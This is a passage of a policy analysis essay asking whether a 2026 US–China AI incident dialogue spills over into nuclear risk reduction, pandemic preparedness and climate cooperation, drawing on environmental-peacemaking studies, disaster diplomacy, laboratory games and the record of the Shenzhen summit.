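Research on environmental peacemaking comes closer because it covers enemies. Its supporters argue that a shared river or forest gives hostile governments a practical problem they can only solve together, and that working on it builds trust. Ide (2018), in *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, tested this by asking whether international rivals were more likely to reconcile after signing an agreement on fresh water or a cross-border nature reserve.

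The statistical part covered 3,164 cases from 1946 to 2010, each a pair of states in one year, according to *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, Ide's later summary of this research. It counted only agreements with concrete provisions for exchange or cooperation. Ide then compared 20 cases to see which combinations of conditions went with success, and studied six of them in detail. Reconciliation was significantly more likely in the five years after an agreement.

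However, the agreements had no effect where reconciliation had not already begun, and they were usually not the main reason for it. They worked better where both states were politically stable, paid attention to the environment and had cooperated on it before. The link is carry-over only if environmental agreements speed up reconciliation, and they may instead simply be one of the things governments sign during it.

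The case studies provide limited evidence of carry-over. Israel and Jordan coordinated over water in the 1980s, while they were still formally at war. In the peace talks of the 1990s, negotiators often turned to water to make progress when they were stuck on another issue, so water cooperation seems to have made a real contribution. The evidence from Turkey and Syria is weaker because their leaders had already decided to improve relations in the early 2000s, and used projects such as a Friendship Dam on the Orontes River to show that they meant it. The Syrian civil war ended this cooperation in 2011.

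Treaties may exist only on paper, so Ide and Adrien Detges repeated the test with event data. They counted friendly acts over water, such as scientific exchanges and economic support, between states that shared a river basin from 1956 to 2006. They then checked whether each pair moved up a five-step scale from severe rivalry to a security community, in which war between members is out of the question. Pairs with more friendly acts in the previous ten years were more likely to move up. The result was less robust when they counted only the previous five years, and changes such as the end of the Cold War seemed to matter more than friendly acts over water.

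For pairs of states in intense conflict, the link was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Water cooperation may still have an effect between bitter enemies, but this result gives little evidence that it does. Detges and Ide, in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, call water an easy entry point for cooperation, which seems fair for states whose relations are already tolerable. Even then there are limits, since Ide's review of the wider literature, *The impact of environmental cooperation on peacemaking*, found that such cooperation is unlikely to lead to substantial integration between states.

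The AI dialogue meets some of Ide's conditions. Relations between the United States and China improved during 2026, and both governments are fairly stable. But they have almost no tradition of cooperating on AI, and AI is much more closely tied to military rivalry than a river usually is. I expect the dialogue to have a smaller effect than the one Ide found, and 2027 would probably be too early to look for it.

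### Earthquakes as accidental experiments

A thaw between rivals can lead to both a water treaty and cooperation on other issues, which makes it hard to tell whether the treaty itself helped. Disasters such as earthquakes avoid this problem because they strike whether relations are good or bad. If disaster aid brings rivals together, relations should improve more often after earthquakes than in other years.

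Ilan Kelman collected such cases in *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012). The best known is that of Greece and Turkey, whose foreign ministers agreed in June 1999 to start talks on tourism, the environment and other practical matters. That August, an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey. Another struck Athens three weeks later, and each country sent rescuers to the other. In December, Greece dropped its objection to Turkey's becoming a candidate for EU membership. The earthquakes did not start the talks, but they made them more popular and probably faster.

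Disasters did little to improve relations where no such process existed. After an earthquake destroyed much of the Iranian city of Bam in December 2003, American military aircraft delivered aid. Washington then offered to send a delegation led by Senator Elizabeth Dole, but Iran declined, and relations soon returned to what they had been. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 allows an unusually direct comparison because it hit two countries with civil wars on the same day. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the government had already been seeking talks with the rebels, the two sides signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over who should distribute the aid and were back at war in 2006.

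Kelman concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy that already has some other basis, but do not create it. This is consistent with Ide's finding, and the two together are more convincing than either alone because the timing of the disasters had nothing to do with politics. But the evidence is still a set of case studies that were not chosen at random, and researchers are less likely to study a rivalry in which an earthquake changed nothing.

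A serious AI accident would be like an earthquake in that no government would choose its date. But one country could suspect another of causing the accident, whereas nobody in Athens blamed Turkey for the earthquake there.

### Two games in a laboratory

Experimenters can remove the common cause by randomly assigning who cooperates. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public good games and enforced cooperation in only one.

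In a typical game of this kind, four players each have 10 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, but 0.4 to each of the four if the player puts it into a common pool. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 16 instead of 10. But each player loses 0.6 on every token contributed, so each earns more by keeping tokens and letting the others contribute. A rule that punishes players for holding back solves this problem in the game it covers. Engl and colleagues asked what players would then do in the game without a rule.

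They contributed more there as well. In an earlier version of the paper, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) estimated this increase at up to 30 to 40% of the increase in the game where the rule applied. If a rule raised contributions in that game by 5 tokens, contributions in the other game would rise by up to 1.5 or 2. Players also came to expect more cooperation from others, even strangers, and became more willing to cooperate if others did, which looks like the beginning of generalized trust.

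These experiments are the cleanest evidence that carry-over happens at all. Their players are usually students, but that may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. An official who got used to honest AI reports might well become more trusting, as a student does.

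The laboratory results are much harder to apply to states than to individual officials. The same people played both games, whereas different officials in Washington and Beijing handle AI, warheads and outbreaks. The two games were also identical, while a government can easily tell an AI alert from an arms limit. The players had no history of hostility, and an experimenter enforced the rule, which nobody can do between the United States and China.

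All these differences, except perhaps the first, probably weaken carry-over between rival states, so 30 to 40% is best read as a generous upper limit. The first could strengthen or weaken it, since a leader who controls both issues may apply a lesson from one to the other more forcefully than a student would. Experimenters could test some of this easily by having one person play the first game and a teammate play the second, or by starting with groups that have already cheated each other.

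### A test for the AI dialogue

A fair test should start when the incident channel begins to work, not when the presidents announced it, because officials can learn very little from an announcement. Researchers should record what governments do and when, rather than friendly statements or the number of meetings, which are too easy to produce.

| Area | Outcomes to track |
| --- | --- |
| AI | Alerts sent, answered and followed up |
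| Nuclear weapons | Official talks on nuclear risks, advance notice of missile tests, crisis calls answered |
| Disease | Days between detecting an unusual outbreak and telling the other government, samples and genetic data shared |
| Climate | Emissions data exchanged, joint measures put into practice |
| Matters that AI should not affect | Passenger flights between the two countries, loans of pandas |

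The last row tests for a general thaw in relations. Better relations would probably lead to more flights, panda loans and nuclear talks, whereas an AI incident channel probably would not lead to more panda loans. If all the measures improve together, a thaw is a more likely explanation than the AI channel.

Researchers also need comparison pairs of rivals without AI talks, to account for changes that affect all countries, such as a new pandemic. They could use the United States and Russia or China and India, since neither pair is known to have a comparable dialogue on AI risks. Neither pair is ideal, because Russia joined the three-way talks in Shenzhen, which covered nuclear arms, and China and India's own relations have improved modestly since they agreed on border patrols in October 2024.

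Suppose that after the AI channel opens, cooperative steps between the United States and China rise from 2 to 5 a year on nuclear issues and from 2 to 4 on unrelated issues. Nuclear cooperation has then grown by one step a year more than the thaw alone would suggest. Suppose also that in the comparison pairs both kinds of step rise from 1 to 2 a year, so nuclear cooperation has no extra growth there. The estimated carry-over is (3 − 2) − (1 − 1), or one nuclear step a year. Comparing nuclear steps alone would give 3 − 1 = 2, which wrongly includes one step a year that came from the thaw.

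If nuclear cooperation was already growing before the channel opened, or if each nuclear step came before the AI step that supposedly caused it, the influence probably ran from nuclear cooperation to AI. The timing should also fit the mechanism. A traded concession should follow within weeks or months, and spillover should follow a request from the people who run the channel. An effect through trust should be clearest after one side answered an alert honestly even though this hurt its own interests. For a wider reconciliation, the environmental studies suggest waiting five to ten years.

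Statistics alone will not show whether AI cooperation between one pair of states carries over to other issues. Suppose it raised the chance of a nuclear deal in any year from 30% to 40%, a worthwhile gain. We would expect four deals in ten years with AI cooperation and three in ten years without, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need roughly 350 years with AI cooperation and 350 without. Researchers will therefore have to rely mainly on documents and the recollections of the officials involved. Poast had a similar difficulty studying issue linkage, because nobody had kept a list of the offers that failed.

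Suppose the channel works for three years and both sides answer several real alerts, but nuclear and health cooperation then grow no faster than flights and panda loans, and no official on either side can name a step that the AI work made necessary or easier. That would count clearly against large carry-over. A small effect could still exist, but it would be a weak reason for holding AI talks. If cooperation elsewhere fell as the same few officials spent more time on AI, that would be evidence of negative carry-over.

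Researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure, the comparison pairs and the expected delays before the channel opens. Otherwise, after a friendly summit, they will be tempted to pick whichever agreement came next and attribute it to AI diplomacy.

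## From AI talks to nuclear risk reduction

That mistake is easy to make about the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. On the day Trump and Xi discussed AI, they also met Vladimir Putin, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. This was eight weeks after the United States and China had announced their AI incident channel.

The mechanisms imply different outcomes for nuclear weapons. Spillover would bring progress where the AI work requires it, mainly on AI in nuclear command and in the early-warning systems that detect missile launches. Issue linkage would bring progress only where one government had traded something on AI or chips for a nuclear concession. If the AI talks had created generalized trust, progress should extend to limits on warheads and missiles. If the two governments have kept AI separate from other issues, the talks should have had no nuclear effect, but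 the same would be true if the talks had achieved very little on AI itself.

### Arms control without New START

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. The two countries had already used the one extension it allowed. In Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that Trump let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Trump also turned down Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked on a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

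China has refused to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. This gap makes it hard to find a limit that all three would accept. A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China deploy more than twice as many warheads as it now owns. A freeze at present levels would leave the United States and Russia with about eight times as many warheads each as China.

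On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Giving up that many would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China has.

Washington and Beijing last held official arms control talks in November 2023. Their officials met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. In May, three days after China announced the new AI dialogue, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

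### The Shenzhen declaration

The three presidents met for about 80 minutes on 19 November and issued a "Declaration toward Peace" with four short points, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. They committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

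Trump, Putin and Xi set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, although Trump's stated goal for the meeting was denuclearization (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

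Very little of this was new. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their statement went further than the Shenzhen declaration by also expressing a desire for progress on disarmament and, eventually, a world without nuclear weapons. The five governments have held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010, but Kimball says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

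China may have moved slightly. It agreed to three-way discussions of nuclear risks, and the Arms Control Association points out that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first. But if Trump described the Chinese reply accurately, Beijing still makes that demand in private.

Russian officials have given mixed accounts of what comes next. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal nuclear dialogue, with Washington alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also promised working-level coordination. By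 early December, none of the three countries had publicly named a date or a delegation.

Before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested a fair standard for judging it: a commitment by the leaders, together with clear directives to start expert talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but if they gave any directives, they have not published them.

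### Lima and the overlap between AI and nuclear command

The 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons does not by itself show that AI talks help with nuclear risks, because it concerns both issues at once. A researcher who counted it as both an AI agreement and a nuclear agreement would find the two kinds of cooperation rising together that year only because the same agreement was counted twice. Carry-over would require a separate agreement, on missile tests for example, that the governments would not have reached without their work on AI.

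The idea behind the statement also came from nuclear policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former White House official recalls proposing in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department staff found the suggestion odd, but it went into the nuclear review published the next year. According to the South China Morning Post's *Исторический договор* (2026, in Russian translation), Biden raised the matter with China in 2023, and an agreement fell through at the last moment.

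At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons (AFP, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). About 60 of the roughly 100 countries there endorsed it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the principle of human control. He may have found it easier to agree with Biden on one sentence than to join a long text that other governments had drafted.

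The official AI talks in Geneva that May might have helped. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side, said publicly that summer that all countries should accept the principle, according to GZERO Media. But Asia Financial reported that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. On this evidence, the clearest influence ran from nuclear policy to AI diplomacy, since the most concrete understanding there came from an idea nuclear planners had already adopted.

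The Lima statement covers only the final decision. The official in ChinaTalk expects AI to be used throughout the rest of the nuclear command system and to be especially helpful in early warning. Human control over the final decision does not remove the risk of an error earlier in the process. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, and if AI software has wrongly classified a rocket launch as a missile, the president will be deciding based on false information.

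*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but that the effects of military AI depend more on how organisations use it. If spillover were happening, the United States and China should by now be discussing AI in early warning, but they have announced nothing on it.

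Russia, China and the United States came close to a three-way agreement on AI in nuclear command. In the weeks before the Shenzhen summit, negotiators set aside Ukraine and Korea and concentrated on subjects where they might agree, particularly AI in nuclear command, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). A source told the South China Morning Post that this was easily achievable. Yet none of the declaration's four points mentions AI. At most, two of the three countries reached the spoken understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

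Russia is the most likely reason the third did not join. Moscow avoids commitments that would restrict its armed forces' use of AI and has not openly supported the American and Chinese position on human control. It also reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroys the normal chain of command.

This contrast is some evidence that the AI talks helped, because the two countries in an AI dialogue agree on human control and the one outside it does not. But China has other reasons to find the principle easy to accept. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need for a system that can launch within minutes. It also accepted the principle after only one round of official AI talks.

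### Did the AI dialogue lead to the nuclear pledge?

The three governments said in January 2022 that nuclear war must never be fought, nearly two years before Biden and Xi agreed that they needed official AI talks. China therefore did not need an AI dialogue to accept that statement. The promise of a nuclear dialogue is a little newer, but it was not a large step because China already took part in the five-power process.

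Russia made the same pledge without any comparable AI talks with Washington. The two countries' public contacts on AI are about business. In October, Putin's investment envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, spoke of building data centres together, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Дмитриев рассказал о встрече Путина с Уиткоффом* (2026). Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026) reported that he said, a week after the summit, that the United States and China were both interested in joint AI projects with Russia. Neither report describes talks about AI risks. The preparations for Shenzhen did include AI in nuclear command, but a few weeks of drafting for a summit could not have built up trust beforehand.

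The comparison is imperfect because all three agreed to the same text. If the AI talks had made China willing to join, Russia would have benefited too, and the two pairs would look the same even though the talks had worked. The talks could have affected the three-way format in this way, but they are unlikely to have affected the wording, which China had already accepted in 2022.

A general thaw among the leaders explains more. Trump held a separate meeting with Putin, their first talks since Alaska in 2025, and had recently rejected new sanctions on Russia. He has also wanted nuclear talks with both countries since his first term. In the same declaration, the leaders promised to refine more petroleum and criticized the International Criminal Court, neither of which can plausibly be credited to the AI dialogue. Three presidents who wanted to issue a joint statement would look for language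 they could all accept, and a sentence they had all accepted before was an obvious choice.

China's reported motive fits this explanation too. A source told the South China Morning Post that Beijing saw progress on nuclear issues as a way to stabilise its relations with Washington. If so, the wish for better relations led to the nuclear pledge, as it probably led to the AI dialogue.

| Mechanism | Expected nuclear progress | Record up to early December 2026 |
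| --- | --- | --- |
| Spillover | On AI in nuclear command and early warning | An unwritten US–China understanding on military AI, by the American account; nothing public on early warning |
| Issue linkage | Where AI or chips were part of a trade | No such trade in public |
| Generalized trust | On arms control more widely | No limits and no negotiations |
| Compartmentalization | None | Consistent with the record, but so are weak AI talks |

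The only bargain anyone has described, in Trump's Fox News interview, would trade American warheads for a halt to China's build-up and would not involve AI. The evidence fits the prediction about trust least well. In September 2024, when there had been one official meeting on AI, China gave advance notice of a missile test in the Pacific. In July 2026, two months after agreeing to the new dialogue, it fired a missile from a submarine without the customary notice, according to the South China Morning Post. China's practice on giving notice seems to have got worse as its AI talks with Washington resumed, although this was only one test and the new dialogue had not yet met.

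Compartmentalization seems to fit the outcome best but probably does not explain it, since the governments' negotiators discussed both AI and nuclear weapons for the same summit. The AI talks more likely had little effect on nuclear risk reduction because they had achieved so little.

### What the AI work could still contribute

Perry World House makes the best case for going further, arguing that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on the interest in managing AI. Negotiators could use companies' published testing standards, which are easier to cite in an agreement than secret weapons programmes. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement need not be out of date within months. This is a proposal for a research project, not a finding, and a commercial test may reveal little about a classified military system. But the approach has an advantage with China, because rules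 on the use of AI in early warning do not depend on how many warheads each country has and so avoid the dispute that blocks arms control.

The same is true of nuclear fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own weapons systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. American and Chinese experts discussed them in Beijing on 9 and 10 November, at the third meeting of an unofficial dialogue. NTI reports that they worked on common principles for such reviews and compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks.

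The American team included Paul Dean, who as an official in 2024 had urged China and Russia to promise human control, and Rebecca Hersman, who now works at the AI research institute GovAI and once headed the Pentagon agency that paid for the earlier nuclear talks with China. Participants in those earlier talks took years to agree on what basic terms meant. If these experts settled what counts as human control or as an AI failure in a warning system, official negotiators could start from their definitions. But the choice of people suggests that nuclear experts are bringing their methods to AI at least as much as the reverse.

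An incident channel could reduce nuclear risk more directly. In September, experts from another US–China dialogue warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals.

A channel that prevented such a mistake would make nuclear war less likely even if the two governments still refused to cooperate on warheads, missile tests or anything else nuclear, so this would not be carry-over in the strict sense. Preventing such a mistake would also be a better reason to hold AI talks than the hope that they will revive arms control.

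But Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, are economic officials, and their staff would need to get a warning about a nuclear network to military commanders almost at once. If the people who set up the channel ask for a direct connection to the two militaries and get one, that would be the first clear case of spillover from AI to nuclear risk.

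## From AI talks to pandemic and climate cooperation

Pandemics and climate change are useful test cases for how AI cooperation might spread, because AI is tied directly to biology but only weakly to the climate. If cooperation spreads because one task requires another, it should reach biosecurity well before it reaches carbon emissions. If it spreads because the two governments come to trust each other more, both areas should benefit.

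### The ties to biology and to electricity

Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen could ask an AI model for help, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can prevent this alone. Suppose American models refuse 99% of such requests, while an equally knowledgeable Chinese model refuses 80%. A terrorist will use the Chinese model, so raising the American figure to 99.9% makes almost no difference, even to Americans. These numbers are invented, but *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

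A company that runs a model on its own computers can block such requests. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards against sensitive questions about biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download one and train it to stop refusing. MacCarthy and Schonander's later Brookings proposal for the AI talks calls the security of such models an unsolved technical problem and recommends that the two countries work on it together. It advises against pressing China over open models, which is probably right as diplomacy, because Beijing would see pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. But this approach leaves the largest gap in the defences open until the research succeeds.

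AI affects the climate mainly through the electricity used for computing. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, with roughly 45% of that in the United States and 25% in China. An agreement on every data centre in both countries would therefore have covered only about 1% of the world's electricity use. The agency expected data centres' consumption to roughly double by 2030, but each government is trying to build computing capacity faster than the other, so neither has much interest in a joint limit.

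Officials can also run an AI incident channel without any agreement on emissions. A limit on training advanced models might link AI and climate cooperation slightly more closely, since inspectors could check it partly by monitoring data centres' power use, and climate negotiators could use the same figures. But no such agreement exists, and the benefit to climate talks would be modest.

### What each mechanism predicts

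| Mechanism | Deliberate misuse of biology | Natural outbreaks | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spillover | Progress here first, because AI safeguards alone are not enough | Some progress later, if at all | Little or none |
| Generalized trust | Progress | Progress | Progress |
| Issue linkage | Only if one side pays for tighter safeguards, perhaps with chips | Only if China trades early outbreak data for something it wants | Very little, since Washington is not asking for emission cuts |

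The last entry would have been different a few years ago. When China suspended climate talks in 2022, it was withholding something the Biden administration wanted. The Trump administration does not want climate cooperation, so Beijing can't offer it in exchange for concessions or punish Washington by withdrawing it.

### From misuse to natural outbreaks

Stopping deliberate misuse is mostly a job for AI companies, firms that sell synthetic DNA, and the people who guard laboratories. Responding to natural outbreaks involves many more people. A doctor has to notice an unusual illness, local officials have to report it, a laboratory has to identify the pathogen, and governments have to share samples before companies can develop vaccines.

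Progress on misuse could still gradually extend to the rest. A model's refusal to help is only one barrier, and someone who gets instructions elsewhere may still need to buy DNA. Officials worried about AI misuse therefore have a reason to ask whether sellers in the other country screen their orders. They might then ask about laboratories. Singer points out that better physical security at biological laboratories would have to be global, and thinks the United States and China must lay the foundation for it. If an attack happened anyway, the first sign would probably be sick patients, and their doctors would not immediately know whether the outbreak was natural. Governments that want to detect an attack early therefore need the same surveillance that detects a new influenza.

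This functional link makes spillover more plausible here than anywhere else outside nuclear command. But AI officials have less say at each further step. They can ask a company how it tests a model, but they can't make a provincial hospital report a cluster of pneumonia cases. Once the discussion reaches vaccines, the main questions are who pays and who gets the first doses, and AI safety doesn't help answer them.

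Work on AI misuse could even make outbreak cooperation harder. Scientists who track diseases want genetic sequences in open databases within days, while people who worry about misuse may want to keep some of the same data away from anyone training a model. Singer does not want the two countries to share the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models. That caution is sensible for the AI talks, but it would cause negative carry-over if health ministries applied it to virus sequences.

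Trust also matters more for some of these tasks than for others. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. One excellent laboratory may be enough to produce a vaccine. Climate change depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. Disease surveillance depends on the weakest participant, because one country that hides an outbreak can expose all the others. American officials could benefit from a Chinese vaccine without trusting China much, but an early warning from China is useful only if they believe it.

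American officials now have little reason to believe a Chinese report of an outbreak. The White House website has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". In April 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Two months later, a WHO expert group reported that China still had not provided the genetic sequences from early patients that the group had requested. A few honest AI alerts would not settle that dispute, though they might make American officials more willing to believe a Chinese report of the next outbreak.

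### The WHO and its unfinished agreement

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot sign it until its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing is finished, and it will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produced in a pandemic available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. This would write issue linkage into a treaty, but the details have been hard to settle. Members missed their first deadline in May 2026. In June, WHO appealed to governments in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) for the world to "finish what it started". Members are now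 aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

A week of talks in September produced no consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes a calm atmosphere and some convergence, but delegates were still discussing basic questions such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should belong to the system. In November, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, the leadership of the annex talks was joined by Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, who had helped lead negotiations on the main agreement.

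Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The same order stopped American officials from negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. China supported the agreement and in May 2025 promised the WHO $500 million over five years.

Better relations between Washington and Beijing would do little to help finish the annex, because the main disagreement is between countries where dangerous pathogens are likely to emerge and countries with large drug companies. Washington has been asking individual governments, many of them African, for samples and data in return for health aid. If enough of them agree, Washington will have less reason to want the WHO's system.

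Trust in China could make more difference to American membership of the WHO. In his withdrawal order, Trump criticised the organisation's handling of a pandemic that "arose out of Wuhan, China", and complained that China paid far less than the United States. Part of the American objection to the WHO is therefore about China, and an administration that trusted Beijing more might object less. But many of Trump's supporters also dislike the WHO because of the advice it gave during the pandemic, and Chinese honesty about AI would not change that.

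A direct line between Chinese and US health authorities is also more valuable now that the United States has left the World Health Organization, to which China reports outbreaks. The AI incident channel could serve as a model. Neither government has shown any public sign of working on such a line.

### Whether the AI talks took up biology

Many who wanted the AI talks also wanted them to cover biology. The consultant Paul Triolo proposed red lines that would cover biosecurity, and MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of subjects includes biological weapons. Experts in the unofficial talks seem to share the concern. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one of these dialogues for seven years, discusses AI-enabled biological risk as a worry both sides share.

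Nothing published by early December 2026 shows that the official talks took it up. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) described the May agreement only in general terms, as a way to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to discuss testing, human control and incident alerts, but EconoTimes noted that China's summary did not list even those subjects. According to AsiaOne, the one AI result Bessent reported afterwards concerned military decisions.

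The officials may have discussed biology in private. Developers often test advanced models for dangerous biological knowledge, so a serious exchange on testing would probably include it. But the choice of negotiators makes biology less likely to come up. According to a Fudan University essay written after the May summit, assigning the AI dialogue to the trade teams would pull it towards trade matters such as export controls. Washington has kept export controls off the agenda, but neither side's negotiators are responsible for laboratories or disease.

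Carry-over would begin when the two governments did something beyond AI that they would not otherwise have done, such as agreeing on how DNA sellers should screen orders. An agreement on testing models for biological risk would not by itself qualify, and neither does the Lima statement. The governments have announced no step that would. Trump's proposal for AI verification of the biological weapons ban came eight months before the new AI dialogue, so the dialogue cannot have produced it.

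### Climate diplomacy without Washington

In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. That month Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027.

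China remains in both treaties and presents itself as their defender. In June 2026 a Chinese minister said that climate cooperation must go on despite the American absence (Euronews, *Chinese Minister*, 2026). But most of China's demands are directed at other countries. Before COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November, vice-minister Li Gao asked for attention to rich countries' inadequate emission cuts and financial support, and to trade measures that could undermine climate action (*China calls for COP31 to focus on implementation and climate finance*, 2026). He also wanted a plan for developed countries to deliver the $300 billion a year they have promised by 2035 (Patel and Liu, *China Briefing 12 November 2026*, 2026). China, Brazil, South Africa and India also objected to carbon border charges, which tax imports according to the emissions from making them.

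COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overarching agreement. Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026) gives two main reasons. The EU, Pacific island nations and others rejected the final text because it did not directly mention fossil fuels, and many poorer countries objected that it contained no clear promises of money. Neither dispute was mainly between the United States and China, although the one over money would have been easier to settle if the United States had been willing to pay.

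There seem to have been no official climate talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026. The State Department had closed its climate negotiations office in 2025, which left Chinese officials with few counterparts. On energy, the two governments came closest over fossil fuels. In September, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia promised in a declaration to produce more refined petroleum, but it gave no specifics or timelines, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Liu and Patel (2026) in *China Briefing 26 November 2026*.

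Neither deal will affect the climate much. Burning 10 million tonnes of coal releases about 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but China burns more than 4 billion tonnes of coal a year and may buy less from other suppliers. The deals are more interesting as evidence about issue linkage. The two governments bargained over energy in the same autumn as they discussed AI, and they traded the kinds of energy each wanted to sell or buy.

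Countries can make progress on climate without cooperating. Liu and Patel report an International Energy Agency projection that China's stated policies would cut its energy-related emissions by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, the largest absolute fall of any region. China can make those cuts for its own reasons, including the industry it has built around solar panels and batteries, whether or not the United States reciprocates. In Keohane's terms, this would be harmony, or simply self-interest. The cuts could not be credited to the AI dialogue, which could do little to speed them up.

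### AI and climate talks moved together until 2025

In May 2024, US and Chinese climate envoys met in Washington a few days before the two countries' AI delegations met in Geneva. Both sets of talks lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025, and only the AI talks resumed in 2026. The close timing of the 2024 meetings is therefore weak evidence that cooperation on one issue was helping the other.

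The simplest explanation is that the Biden administration wanted both AI talks and cooperation on health and climate, while the Trump administration wants only the AI talks. The new AI dialogue cannot have pushed health or climate off the agenda, because the American withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement took effect about four months before Trump and Xi agreed to it. Trump had ordered both withdrawals on his first day back in office.

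The friendlier mood of 2026 extended to some other subjects. Along with the AI channel, the September summit produced tariff cuts and two pandas for an American zoo. A new trade board also started work that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But official cooperation on disease and climate did not visibly improve.

This is weak evidence against the idea that goodwill spreads to every issue, because American politics may have blocked cooperation in both areas regardless of what happened on AI.

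### Why politics at home limits what a null result can show

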